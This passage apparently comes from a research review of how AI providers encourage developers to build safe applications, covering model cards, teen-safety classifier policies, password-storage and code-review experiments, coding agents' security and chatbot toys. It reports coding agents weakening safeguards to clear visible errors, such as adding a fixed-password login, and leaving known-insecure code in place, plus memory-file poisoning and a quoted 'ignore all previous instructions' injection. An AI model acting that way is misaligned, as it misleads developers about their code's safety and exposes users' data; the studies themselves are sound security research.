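The 50% rates are still invented, and there were probably fewer developers than downloads. Security companies download such lists to write about them and sell products that address them, and employees of large firms download them for audits. Some people will have downloaded the file twice, and many won't have read it. The project doesn't report how many applications changed.

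Researchers could estimate adoption by sampling public code before and after publication and counting how often it contains a mistake that the list's new edition warns about, such as putting access keys in system prompts. Comparing the change with that for mistakes the list doesn't mention would help separate the list's influence from general improvement.

### Model cards

A model card is a short document that typically covers how the maker trained a model, what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads.

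The researchers used a program to look for keywords that mark each section of a card.

| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Makers describe how they built a model much more often than how it fails. About 5,600 models, roughly 7% of the total, had a model card with a section on limitations. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since a keyword search can miss a warning under an unusual heading. Of the cards that described a model's uses, only 8.1% mentioned uses to avoid.

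Gao and colleagues' respondents named poor documentation of models and datasets as one of their two biggest obstacles, which is understandable given these figures. Environmental impact was the rarest section, and in 542 of the 639 cards that had one, a model-building tool had written it automatically for people who might never have thought to include it. Tools could improve documentation by adding test results in the same way, though they could not easily describe limitations that nobody has tested for.

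Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group, though the researchers note that the weeks afterward included Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect. Weekly downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%.

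Even a clear rise would show only that more people chose the models. The experiment did not measure whether anyone read the section on limitations or built a safer application because of it. The results also come from 2022 and from a site where anyone can upload a model, so they are weak evidence of how well a company such as Anthropic documents its own models.

### Guidance that a classifier can run

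In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies that developers can use without translating them into code. Each policy defines one kind of harmful content and is written as a prompt. The first six cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services.

The programmer of the homework helper could use them as follows:

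1. The programmer chooses the policies that suit the application, perhaps the ones on body ideals and dangerous challenges.
2. For each reply, the application sends the text and a policy to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run.
3. The classifier decides whether the reply breaks the policy.
4. The programmer's own code shows the reply, replaces it or alerts a teacher.

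The policies also work with other reasoning models, and a developer can apply them to stored conversations instead of live ones. Because the policies are plain text, developers can change them without machine learning skills. If the filter kept blocking algebra problems about calories, the programmer could add a sentence that allows them. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt and translate the policies.

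The package gives developers something they can run, which Acar and colleagues seldom found alongside the advice in the 19 guides. It also supplies expert knowledge that many developers lack. Developers still have to hear about the policies, set up and pay for a second model, and write the code in step 4, so the package remains an optional safeguard. OpenAI calls it a starting point and says that it does not cover the company's internal policies in full.

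None of the six policies addresses the tutor's most likely failure, which is doing the student's homework. A separate policy from everyone.ai, one of the organizations that advised OpenAI, comes closest. It covers risks such as overreliance, where young people depend too much on the model.

OpenAI gave no uptake figures when it released the policies, and it would have trouble collecting any. It distributes the policies as open source through a shared code repository, and a developer can run the classifier on any server without contacting OpenAI. The company can count the accounts that call its free moderation service, but nobody has an equivalent record for these policies. Counting copies in public code would miss every closed product, including most small commercial applications with teenage users.

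### Asking for secure passwords

A reminder gives developers very little information and only prompts them to do something they might already know how to do. The best evidence that reminders can work comes from a series of experiments on storing passwords.

A program should store a hash of each password, never the password itself. A hash is a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the password. Before hashing, the program should add a salt, a random value that gives two users with the same password different hashes. It should also repeat the calculation many times to slow down an attacker who steals the database and tests guesses.

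In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to a day to write the registration page of a social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java tools, leaving them to think of security themselves. Half of each group used Spring, which includes a ready-made function for storing passwords safely, and the other half had to implement secure storage themselves.

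All ten students who received no request stored the passwords as plain text. Five of them had Spring's safe function available, but it did nothing unless a developer called it. Of the ten who received the request, seven used some form of hashing, and four met the researchers' standard for good practice. Three of those four used Spring's function, though one of the three didn't get the registration page working.

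Knowledge made little difference. One student who scored 23 out of 28 on self-rated security expertise stored passwords in plain text, while another who scored 8 met the standard after receiving the request. In an earlier trial run, some students who hadn't received the request already had the skill to store passwords securely, but they went back to fix their code only after seeing questions about password storage in the final questionnaire.

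A second study added 20 more students. Across both studies, 12 of the 20 students who received the request hashed the passwords, and none of the other 20 did. But 15 of the 28 who did not hash them said they would have done so for a real employer. If so, the result was due to the laboratory setting.

### Hiring freelancers

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. The freelancers had a median of eight years' programming experience, and only one suspected that the job was part of a study. In the job description, the researchers asked 21 of them to store passwords securely and didn't mention secure storage to the other 22.

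The table compares their first submissions with those of the first 20 students. "Good practice" means a score of at least 6 on the researchers' 7-point scale.

| | Any hashing, not asked | Any hashing, asked | Good practice, not asked | Good practice, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Freelancers | 4 of 22 | 13 of 21 | 2 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

The request also made freelancers' odds of hashing the passwords about 6.5 times as high, although the sample was so small that the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 37. But only about a quarter of the freelancers who received it followed good practice. Several used MD5, an outdated method that attackers can compute extremely quickly. Others used Base64, which one of them called "very tough to decrypt", although it only rewrites text in a different alphabet and anyone can reverse it.

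When a freelancer's first submission stored the password in plain text, the supposed start-up asked them to store it securely. All 18 freelancers who were asked changed their code, some within minutes, but only 12 added hashing and only four followed good practice. One called the change "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for 20 euros more.

Many freelancers thought the client should put security in the requirements, including some whose own job description had included it. Widder and Nafus found the same division of responsibility among AI engineers, though here the client is at the end of the chain. Clients who want security may also have to pay more for it. At 100 euros, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job that mentioned security, and 12 of 18 accepted the one that didn't. They gave many reasons for declining, so the difference is only weak evidence.

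In the final questionnaire, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had just submitted an insecure solution. Answers in any survey of developers may be similarly unreliable.

A later experiment used 36 company developers, who knew that they were taking part in research. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that these developers wrote more secure code than the students or freelancers, but that they too did better when asked for security. When the researchers repeated the freelancer study and openly called it a study, the results did not change significantly, which suggests the fake company was less essential than it had seemed.

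In all of these experiments, the researchers measured behavior by examining the code. None of the experiments lasted longer than one job of a few hours or days, so they can't show whether a developer who heard the request once would remember it on the next project.

### Instructions and checklists in code review

Many teams have a second programmer read new code before it goes into the product. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested reminders at this stage. In the online experiment, 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two flaws. It hashed passwords with MD5, and it wrote the user's email address and password to a log when the database returned an error.

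One group received no special instructions. The other three were asked to look for security problems, and two of them also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items that all applied to this code. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
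| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers were about four and a half times as likely to find a given flaw when a one-sentence request asked them to consider security. They found 127 of a possible 234 flaws (54%) with the request and 8 of 66 (12%) without it. Braz and colleagues report that the request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds, which exaggerates the difference here.

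The checklists added no detectable benefit. Groups of about 40 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a seven-item list that pointed reviewers to the answers should have had a large one. Most reviewers who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge, and a checklist item about outdated methods doesn't help someone who doesn't know which methods are outdated.

This result may apply to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, which is in effect a checklist. The programmer who has decided to make the homework helper safe may gain less from the list than from whatever prompted that decision. The comparison isn't exact, because the reviewers were looking for mistakes in finished code, whereas OpenAI's list includes things to build, such as a way to report problems, that even a knowledgeable programmer might not have thought of.

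Only one of the reviewers who received no instructions noticed the password in the log. He worked at a bank that sends out emails warning about this mistake. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can remember repeated warnings about a specific error well enough to notice it later. The experiment measured a single review immediately after the instruction. More than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment never finished it, so those who did may have been more patient than most.

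### Reminders a developer can act on

In the password experiments, "Store the passwords securely" referred to a known task with a standard solution, which most developers can find in an hour. A model provider's safety guidance often has no such standard solution. "Make your tutor safe", for example, could mean filtering replies, testing for prompt injection or checking students' ages, and a developer who had never thought about any of these would have to guess.

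The freelancers who used Base64 guessed at how to protect passwords and got it wrong. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), another study of password storage, similarly finds that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practices. A reminder therefore works better if it names the correct method. For the score lookup, a useful reminder would be to take the student number from the login and never from the model.

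A provider also has to choose when to send a message. The start-up's message worked on most freelancers because it was about code they had just written and still had open. OpenAI could send a similar message when an account declares its first tool, because the request includes the tool's description, which may list a student number among the values the model fills in. An email to every customer about tool safety would reach more people, but most of them would have no tool to fix and would learn to ignore such emails. Library warnings also arrive while developers are working on the relevant code, and in the experiment by Gorski and colleagues they supplied a secure replacement.

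### Workshops and contests

Developers who want to do the right thing often don't know what it is. Reminders don't solve this problem, but training should help. *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 94 programs from a contest that rewarded teams for writing correct, fast and secure code, and then for breaking into one another's programs. Although the participants had some background in security, 78% of the programs contained errors that came from misunderstanding a security concept, while only 21% contained simple slips.

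The contest measured what people built when they had strong reasons to care about security. They didn't need a reminder, but most teams still made important mistakes. Better teaching might have prevented some of these. The study can't show how many, because it did not compare trained programmers with untrained ones.

Weir, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested training more directly in *Interventions for Long-Term Software Security*. They held six hours of workshops over three months for development teams at three organizations, and interviewed team members before the workshops, immediately after and a year later. They concluded that the workshops could help teams with little or no security experience and that the improvement lasted.

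A year is far longer than any of the reminder experiments lasted. But the evidence comes from interviews, the study had no comparison group, and the freelancers showed how unreliable developers' accounts of their own security can be. The organizations had also agreed to spend staff time on security, so they were already unlike most others. A stronger trial would assign teams to workshops at random and examine their code a year later.

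Workshops also need a team. Weir and several colleagues interviewed 12 industry experts before designing the workshops. They found, according to Braz and colleagues, that many of the most effective ways to find security problems depend on one person questioning another. The homework helper's programmer could learn what prompt injection is by taking an online course alone, but nobody would then ask whether the tutor's score lookup had a problem.

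### Colleagues and their substitutes

Developers in companies often hear about useful tools from colleagues. Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill (2014) interviewed 42 professional developers for *Social Influences on Secure Development Tool Adoption*, drawing on research into how new practices spread through a group. They found that whether developers adopted a security tool depended on the people around them and on how they heard about it. The interviews are good evidence of what developers remember influencing them, but the study didn't measure how much safer their code became.

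Some of the developers trusted people with strong reputations on the internet as much as they trusted colleagues. This is encouraging for small developers, since a programmer working alone can follow a respected engineer's blog as easily as anyone else. It is also risky, because about a third of the security answers from the most reputable users on Stack Overflow were insecure. Bloggers also write for thousands of strangers with different applications, so they can't look at each programmer's code as a colleague could.

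An AI coding assistant can also look at the code itself, but the programmer may have to ask it to consider safety, and so may still need a reminder to ask.

Customers could also remind developers about safety. A teacher doesn't need to understand tools or system prompts to ask whether one student can see another's scores. The freelancers' supposed client showed no more expertise than that, yet all 18 freelancers who received the client's one short message changed their code in response. Only four of them changed it well, however, and a real client who accepted anything that looked scrambled could not have identified those four.

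## AI coding assistants as the source of integration code

The programmer of the homework helper may never open a quickstart, a guide or a list of risks, because an AI coding assistant can build the whole application from a short description, including the code that calls the model. As with copied sample code, the application starts with whatever safeguards the assistant includes, but here the programmer may not have read any of the code.

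Many developers now hand whole tasks to coding agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day, and a report by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. The share is lower among public projects. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of February 2026, though an agent doesn't always leave a trace. None of these figures is specific to applications built on AI models, but the people who build them seem unlikely to use agents less than other developers do.

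Agents also let people who can't program publish applications, and most of these people have little use for a quickstart guide. Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions, reported over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 (cited in Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*).

Model providers have more control over the code that AI agents write than over the answers on Stack Overflow, because they make some of the most popular agents. OpenAI can change how its agent, Codex, writes code that calls the OpenAI API, but it can't rewrite a forum answer about that API. It has less influence when a developer uses Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to build on OpenAI's models.

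### ChatGPT in place of Stack Overflow

Early assistants repeated many of the mistakes in the code that developers showed them. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 100 Stack Overflow questions about encryption in Java, all from discussions that contained at least one known security mistake. Only three of ChatGPT's answers were free of mistakes. The accepted answers on Stack Overflow weren't much better. In the larger sample from which the questions came, 209 discussions with an accepted answer contained mistakes, and only 17 of those accepted answers (8%) offered a fix or a warning.

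When the researchers asked for a "secure" solution, 42 of ChatGPT's answers had no mistakes. ChatGPT corrected another 26 when asked about the exact line that contained a mistake, but finding that line is the hard part for a developer. Most of the remaining 32 answers used CBC encryption, which Firouzi and Ghafari counted as a mistake because it doesn't detect tampering. Some of the experiments with human programmers accepted CBC as secure, so the results aren't directly comparable.

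*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants warn developers who haven't asked about security. The researchers gave three models 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. Other users had pointed out a security problem for half of the questions. For the rest, which had no such warning, the researchers renamed variables and rearranged code so that the models were less likely to recognize it from their training.

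| Model | Warned when people on the site had | Warned when nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

The models warned in 197 of the 900 answers, or 22%. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models relied partly on discussions in their training data. That may not explain the whole gap between the two columns, because flaws that no reader pointed out may also be harder to spot.

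One developer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of some web addresses. All three models explained how to remove them, but none mentioned that the code also switched off certificate checks. When the models did warn about a problem, between 91% and 95% of their warnings gave its cause, compared with 82% of human warnings.

The researchers then took 50 questions for which none of the models had given a warning. When they added "Address security vulnerabilities" to each question, GPT-4 warned about the flaw in 25. When they instead added a description of the flaw from CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, GPT-4 addressed the flaw in 44. However, four of its answers dealt only with the flaw and not with the developer's question.

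All of these models are more than two years old, and so are the assistants in a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues. According to Sajadi and colleagues' summary, the experiment found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in its security. The finding about the code may not hold for current models, but the overconfidence could easily have persisted, since current agents produce more polished code and give people less reason to read it.

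### What current agents write

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 public projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited 200 whose applications were online. AI auditors flagged possible vulnerabilities, and two researchers kept only those that both judged exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. The audit didn't include applications written by people, so it can't show whether AI agents write less secure code than human programmers.

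In 55.5% of cases, the agent broke a rule the user hadn't stated, such as that the server must check whether someone may see a record. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) attributes such omissions to training that rewards code for running and for meeting the literal request. It adds that training a model to avoid harmful content doesn't make its code secure. A provider therefore can't rely on that training to protect data, such as students' grades, in applications the model helps build.

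Agents also have trouble keeping safeguards in place, the last of the four steps from a practice to a running application. In 110 cases, an agent protected one part of an application but not others. One agent added an access check for new requests but left 11 older entry points open. In another 100 cases, an agent weakened a safeguard to make a visible error go away. When a login service failed in one project, the agent added a second login with a fixed password.

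Existing code influences the code an agent adds. Sun and colleagues removed pieces of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write replacements. They prepared two versions of each of 20 tasks, one with secure code for a similar purpose elsewhere in the project and one with insecure code. The share of secure replacements was on average 35 percentage points lower in the insecure version. Some of the agents ran on recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

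The tasks all involved places where a memory flaw had already occurred, so most projects would probably see an effect smaller than 35 points. In 96 web tasks, insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by only about three points compared with no neighbors. The agents usually knew enough to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time.

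This makes the homework helper's first tool especially important. If the score lookup takes the student number from the login, a coding agent that adds an attendance lookup has a good example to copy. If the score lookup lets the model supply the number, the agent may well repeat that mistake.

### A reminder in the request

Asking an assistant for secure code is the easiest way to steer it, but the results depend on the model and the wording. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reviews several earlier tests. In BaxBench, a benchmark of 392 programming tasks, 11 models wrote the server side of web applications, and roughly half of the working programs were exploitable. A general security reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not the others. In SusVibes, agents added features to existing open-source projects.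 Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about possible vulnerabilities didn't solve the problem.

Andročec's own experiment used a detailed paragraph instead of a general reminder. The paragraph contained an instruction to follow OWASP's best practices and a list of specific measures, such as hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2 and keeping secrets out of the code. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with the paragraph added. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

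The average number of reported problems fell from about 20 to 13.5 per application, with similar results for both agents. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall drop was in configuration problems that scanners easily detect, such as missing security headers. Andročec didn't check whether any of the reported problems were exploitable, so risk may not have fallen by the same proportion.

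The paragraph also increased the applications' use of outside packages, from about three each to more than six, and the number of serious security advisories about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Three of the newly added packages accounted for all the advisories that came only from new packages. Twelve applications used alternatives to those three that met the same requirements, and none of the twelve had a serious advisory. Naming the packages as well as the measures might therefore prevent most of the extra risk, although twelve applications are too few to be sure.

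The agents also treated some of the requirements as features to build. Of 38 applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 included a login or session package when the paragraph was present, compared with 17 without it. A similar paragraph about AI safety could lead an agent to add age checks to a program that sorts invoices.

Deng and colleagues tested shorter additions. They chose 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent to redo the same job. The table shows how often the vulnerability came back in 210 attempts per row. Each row below the first changes one thing.

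| Condition | Vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Mid-range model, short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| "Review your changes" | 23.8% |
| "Write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Reusable security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| "Ready for production" | 11.0% |

The request for production-ready code worked about as well as the security instructions, although it didn't mention security. The detailed request made the code less secure, and Deng and colleagues think this is because the agent followed the technical details too literally and used less judgment. If so, an experienced programmer who specifies every step could get less secure code than a beginner who asks for something ready to publish.

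These rates apply to cases where an agent had already made the mistake once. A reminder may not be enough, because in 90 of the 434 attempts that brought a vulnerability back, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but left the insecure code in place. It often added a warning or comment, but a comment in the source code doesn't protect users whose data has leaked.

### Documentation added to the request

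Documentation can give a model information it lacks, which a reminder can't do. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, tested this on 12 security functions in Java, such as encrypting data or checking a certificate. A search program selected five relevant passages and added them to each request. The researchers varied the materials and wording, and collected 23,760 programs from two models.

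The table gives the share of valid programs that misused a security API. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required API.

| Material added | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| API reference pages | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Working code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
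| Descriptions of common mistakes | 0.0% | 29.5% |

API reference pages, which explain what each function does, helped GPT-5.5 less than a plain instruction to write secure code. Code examples did better for both models, even though the collection contained only 20 of them and 1,269 passages of API reference. This fits the finding that human programmers often need a short working example more than another explanation.

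The zero for GPT-5.5 is less impressive because the descriptions it received covered the same 13 kinds of mistake that the researchers used to judge the code. The descriptions may not help it avoid mistakes that nobody has listed. With them, about 6% of its programs were invalid, compared with none when the researchers supplied code examples. Many of the other differences between materials could be due to the choice of tasks.

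Lu and colleagues gave each model one attempt, with no chance to run the code and correct it. A current agent would probably fix many programs that don't compile. It would probably be less likely to revisit a program that runs but uses a weak key, because the weak key causes no error.

A provider can apply the result fairly directly to its own API. A page that lists the settings of `safety_identifier` is like the API reference in the experiment. An example that creates a different identifier for each student, with a note not to reuse the placeholder, would combine the two kinds of material that worked best.

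### Project instruction files

Developers can write standing instructions for an agent in a file in the project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and several other agents use AGENTS.md. The agent loads the file at the start of every session, so the programmer could write once that every lookup must take the student's identity from the login.

Few of these files mention security. Chatlatanagulchai and Li (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 files from 1,925 projects and found security instructions in 14.8%, while 75.9% explained how to test the code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a similar pattern in 12,110 files for Cursor, another coding tool, where about 4.4% of the classified instructions concerned security. Many projects have no such file at all. A census that *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub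 projects. Combining that figure with the share of files that mention security gives a rough estimate of how many popular projects give agents any security instructions:

0.263 × 0.148 ≈ 0.039

That is about 4%. The two figures come from different samples, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

The evidence on whether the files work is mixed. In one experiment, AGENTS.md files reduced the time agents took, while another, cited in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), found that they tended to reduce task success and raise costs by more than 20%. Neither result concerns security. Agents also follow the instructions less closely as a session goes on, according to a study described in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*

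Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested memory files containing the bad advice that internal code should trust its input and that extra checks are poor engineering. Across 36 programming tasks and three combinations of agent and model, changes in the share of secure results ranged from a drop of 8 percentage points to a rise of 6, with no consistent pattern. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each agent did each task only once per condition and the results varied widely.

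Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The other agent, OpenCode, mentioned it mostly in its reasoning, which developers are less likely to read. In 18 sessions the reasoning described the file as an attack, but some of those sessions still produced insecure code.

A developer's mistake in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md can reach the application. In one project that Deng and colleagues audited, the developer used CLAUDE.md to tell the agent to put an OpenAI access key in the code and hide it by shifting each character one or two places along, and the agent did so. Anyone who read the code could reverse the shift and use the key at the developer's expense.

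Checks outside the model are more reliable than written rules alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when the checks ran, compared with 67% when the rules were only in the prompt. The programmer of the homework helper could write an automatic test in which one student asks for another's scores, and the test would keep working even after the agent stopped following the instruction.

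### Documentation published for agents

A website can publish a file called llms.txt, which points language models to its most useful documentation in plain text. This is useful to model providers mainly because the documentation can be newer than a coding assistant's training data. An assistant that learned about Gemini when the medium filter was the default may write code that relies on a filter Google has since switched off.

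No published study seems to have tested whether llms.txt makes code safer or measured how often agents open the file unprompted. Related evidence suggests that publication alone won't achieve much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports an experiment on open-source projects with rules about AI contributions, in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Agents may have more reason to open API documentation, since they need the right function names to finish the job, but they could find those names without ever reaching the safety page.

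The experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that the page explaining how to declare a tool should also contain a safe example and a common mistake, so that an agent that opens the page for the syntax gets all three.

Google could test this by giving agents two versions of its Gemini documentation, one with the filter settings in the main example and one with them on a separate page, and comparing the applications they build.

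### Stored preferences

Some assistants remember what a developer tells them and use it in later conversations. A developer who turns off certificate checks to fix a problem in one project, and tells the assistant to remember this preference, may get the same code in another project.

In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 programming tasks. For each task, they stored a relevant insecure preference in long-term memory, such as "I prefer using hashlib.sha1() for ease of debugging." Average vulnerability rates rose by 3 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language.

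The researchers also compared a stored preference with the same preference typed into the request. The table gives results for ChatGPT, running GPT-4o in 2025, on 100 Python tasks, each repeated three times. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Preference | Vulnerable programs | Vulnerable programs that came with a warning | Programs that were vulnerable with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
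| None | 53% | 22% | 41% |
| Typed in the request | 61% | 67% | 20% |
| Stored in memory | 64% | 28% | 46% |

ChatGPT wrote only slightly more vulnerable programs when the preference was stored than when it was typed, but more than twice as many vulnerable programs came without a warning. It mentioned the stored preference in only 2% of its answers, so a developer who had forgotten the preference would have had little chance of finding the cause. Chen and colleagues argue that memory weakens ChatGPT's tendency to warn. But ChatGPT warned slightly more often with a stored preference than with none, so the evidence is stronger that memory hides the reason for the bad code.

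Each stored preference matched the weakness that its task tested, so the effect is larger than a random old preference would produce. But removing a bad preference can be harder than adding one. When the researchers stored a preference that explicitly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the old entry every time, while Gemini kept both. The new preference still seemed to cancel most of the old one's effect on Gemini's code.

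Memory can also store good preferences. On tasks where the bad preference had caused the vulnerability, Chen and colleagues stored a general request for secure code. ChatGPT's average vulnerability rate fell from 53% to 22%, but the share of working programs also fell, from 78% to 66%. In one case, ChatGPT added a list of permitted packages that blocked legitimate requests. A narrower preference, such as taking every user's identity from the login, might cause fewer failures.

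An assistant could also check preferences before storing them. The filters Chen and colleagues tested flagged all 57 risky entries, taking an average of one to three seconds per entry. A preference such as "don't moderate replies" would be harder to judge, because its risk depends on the application.

### Whether assistants build in AI safeguards

These experiments measure ordinary software security. No published study appears to have measured how often coding agents add three safeguards specific to AI applications: a content filter that acts on its results, separation of users' text from the developer's instructions, and limits on what a model can do with tools.

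Agents may often leave out content filters. A tutor looks finished without one, and many of the vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues came from rules that users hadn't stated. Agents may more often separate instructions from user messages, since model APIs already provide different places for them. But if an agent pastes the student's question into the developer message, OpenAI's models may give "ignore all previous instructions" the same authority as the rule to give only hints. Tool limits are probably the most worrying of the three, because they resemble the access checks that were missing from many of the audited applications.

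Researchers could test all this by replacing the real model with a stand-in that always misbehaves. That would separate the application's safeguards from the model's own training. A test might go as follows:

1. Write descriptions of about 100 small applications, including tutors, customer-service bots and document tools. Describe only what each should do, and decide in advance which safeguards it needs.
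2. Have several coding agents build each application more than once.
3. Make the stand-in return an obscene reply and see whether the application displays it.
4. Make the stand-in request another user's record and see whether the application fetches it.
5. Capture the application's outgoing request and check whether the user's text appears among the developer's instructions.
6. Repeat the test with one change at a time, such as a request for production-ready code, an instruction file, or a link to the provider's documentation.

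The number of applications matters because agents' results vary so much. In the repeated tasks by Deng and colleagues, 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and condition gave mixed results across three identical attempts. Suppose that an unsafe result occurs 26% of the time without an instruction and 11% with it, close to the effect of asking for production-ready code. The usual formula for comparing two rates, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of applications needed in each condition:

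n ≈ 7.84 × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.11 × 0.89) / (0.26 − 0.11)² ≈ 101

Testing the same descriptions in both conditions could reduce that number, while comparing many instructions at once would increase it.

The test should also count safeguards that an application doesn't need, since Andročec found agents adding logins to applications without users. It should also check that each application still works, because an algebra tutor that blocks every question would pass the filter test.

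## Access rules, vetting and legal duties

A developer can ignore sample code, a security guide or a coding agent's warning and still publish the application. But a model provider can close the developer's account, an app store or shop can refuse the product, and a court can order the developer to pay damages. Makers of toys with built-in chatbots have faced all three, or the prospect of them, in little more than a year. These toys are a severe test of leaving safety to application developers because some of their users are three years old.

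### Kumma the bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that talks with children through an AI model. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other AI toys in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12. Some toys clearly had added safeguards, but these varied in quality and sometimes broke down entirely. Kumma talked at length about sex and brought up ideas that the testers hadn't mentioned. It also gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire and advice on where to find pills, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

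FoloToy's AI toy Kumma ran on an OpenAI model. The week after PIRG published its results, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which prohibit any use that exploits, endangers or sexualizes people under 18. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (Veltman, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that these rules "apply to every developer using our API". FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, but Kumma was back on sale by mid-December, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

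In March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore considers whether FoloToy was lying, had opened a new account under another name, or was running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. In the last case, the claim would also be false, since GPT-5.1 isn't one of those models. OpenAI didn't clarify which explanation was right, so parents who bought the bear that spring couldn't find out which model it used.

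### One age limit for chatbots, another for APIs

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. A company that pays for API access can still build a product for younger children on some of the same models. OpenAI allows several toymakers to do so. It told Ars Technica that such companies must obtain parents' consent and, where it applies, follow the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law on children's data. Anthropic permits products for minors if the developer adds measures such as age verification.

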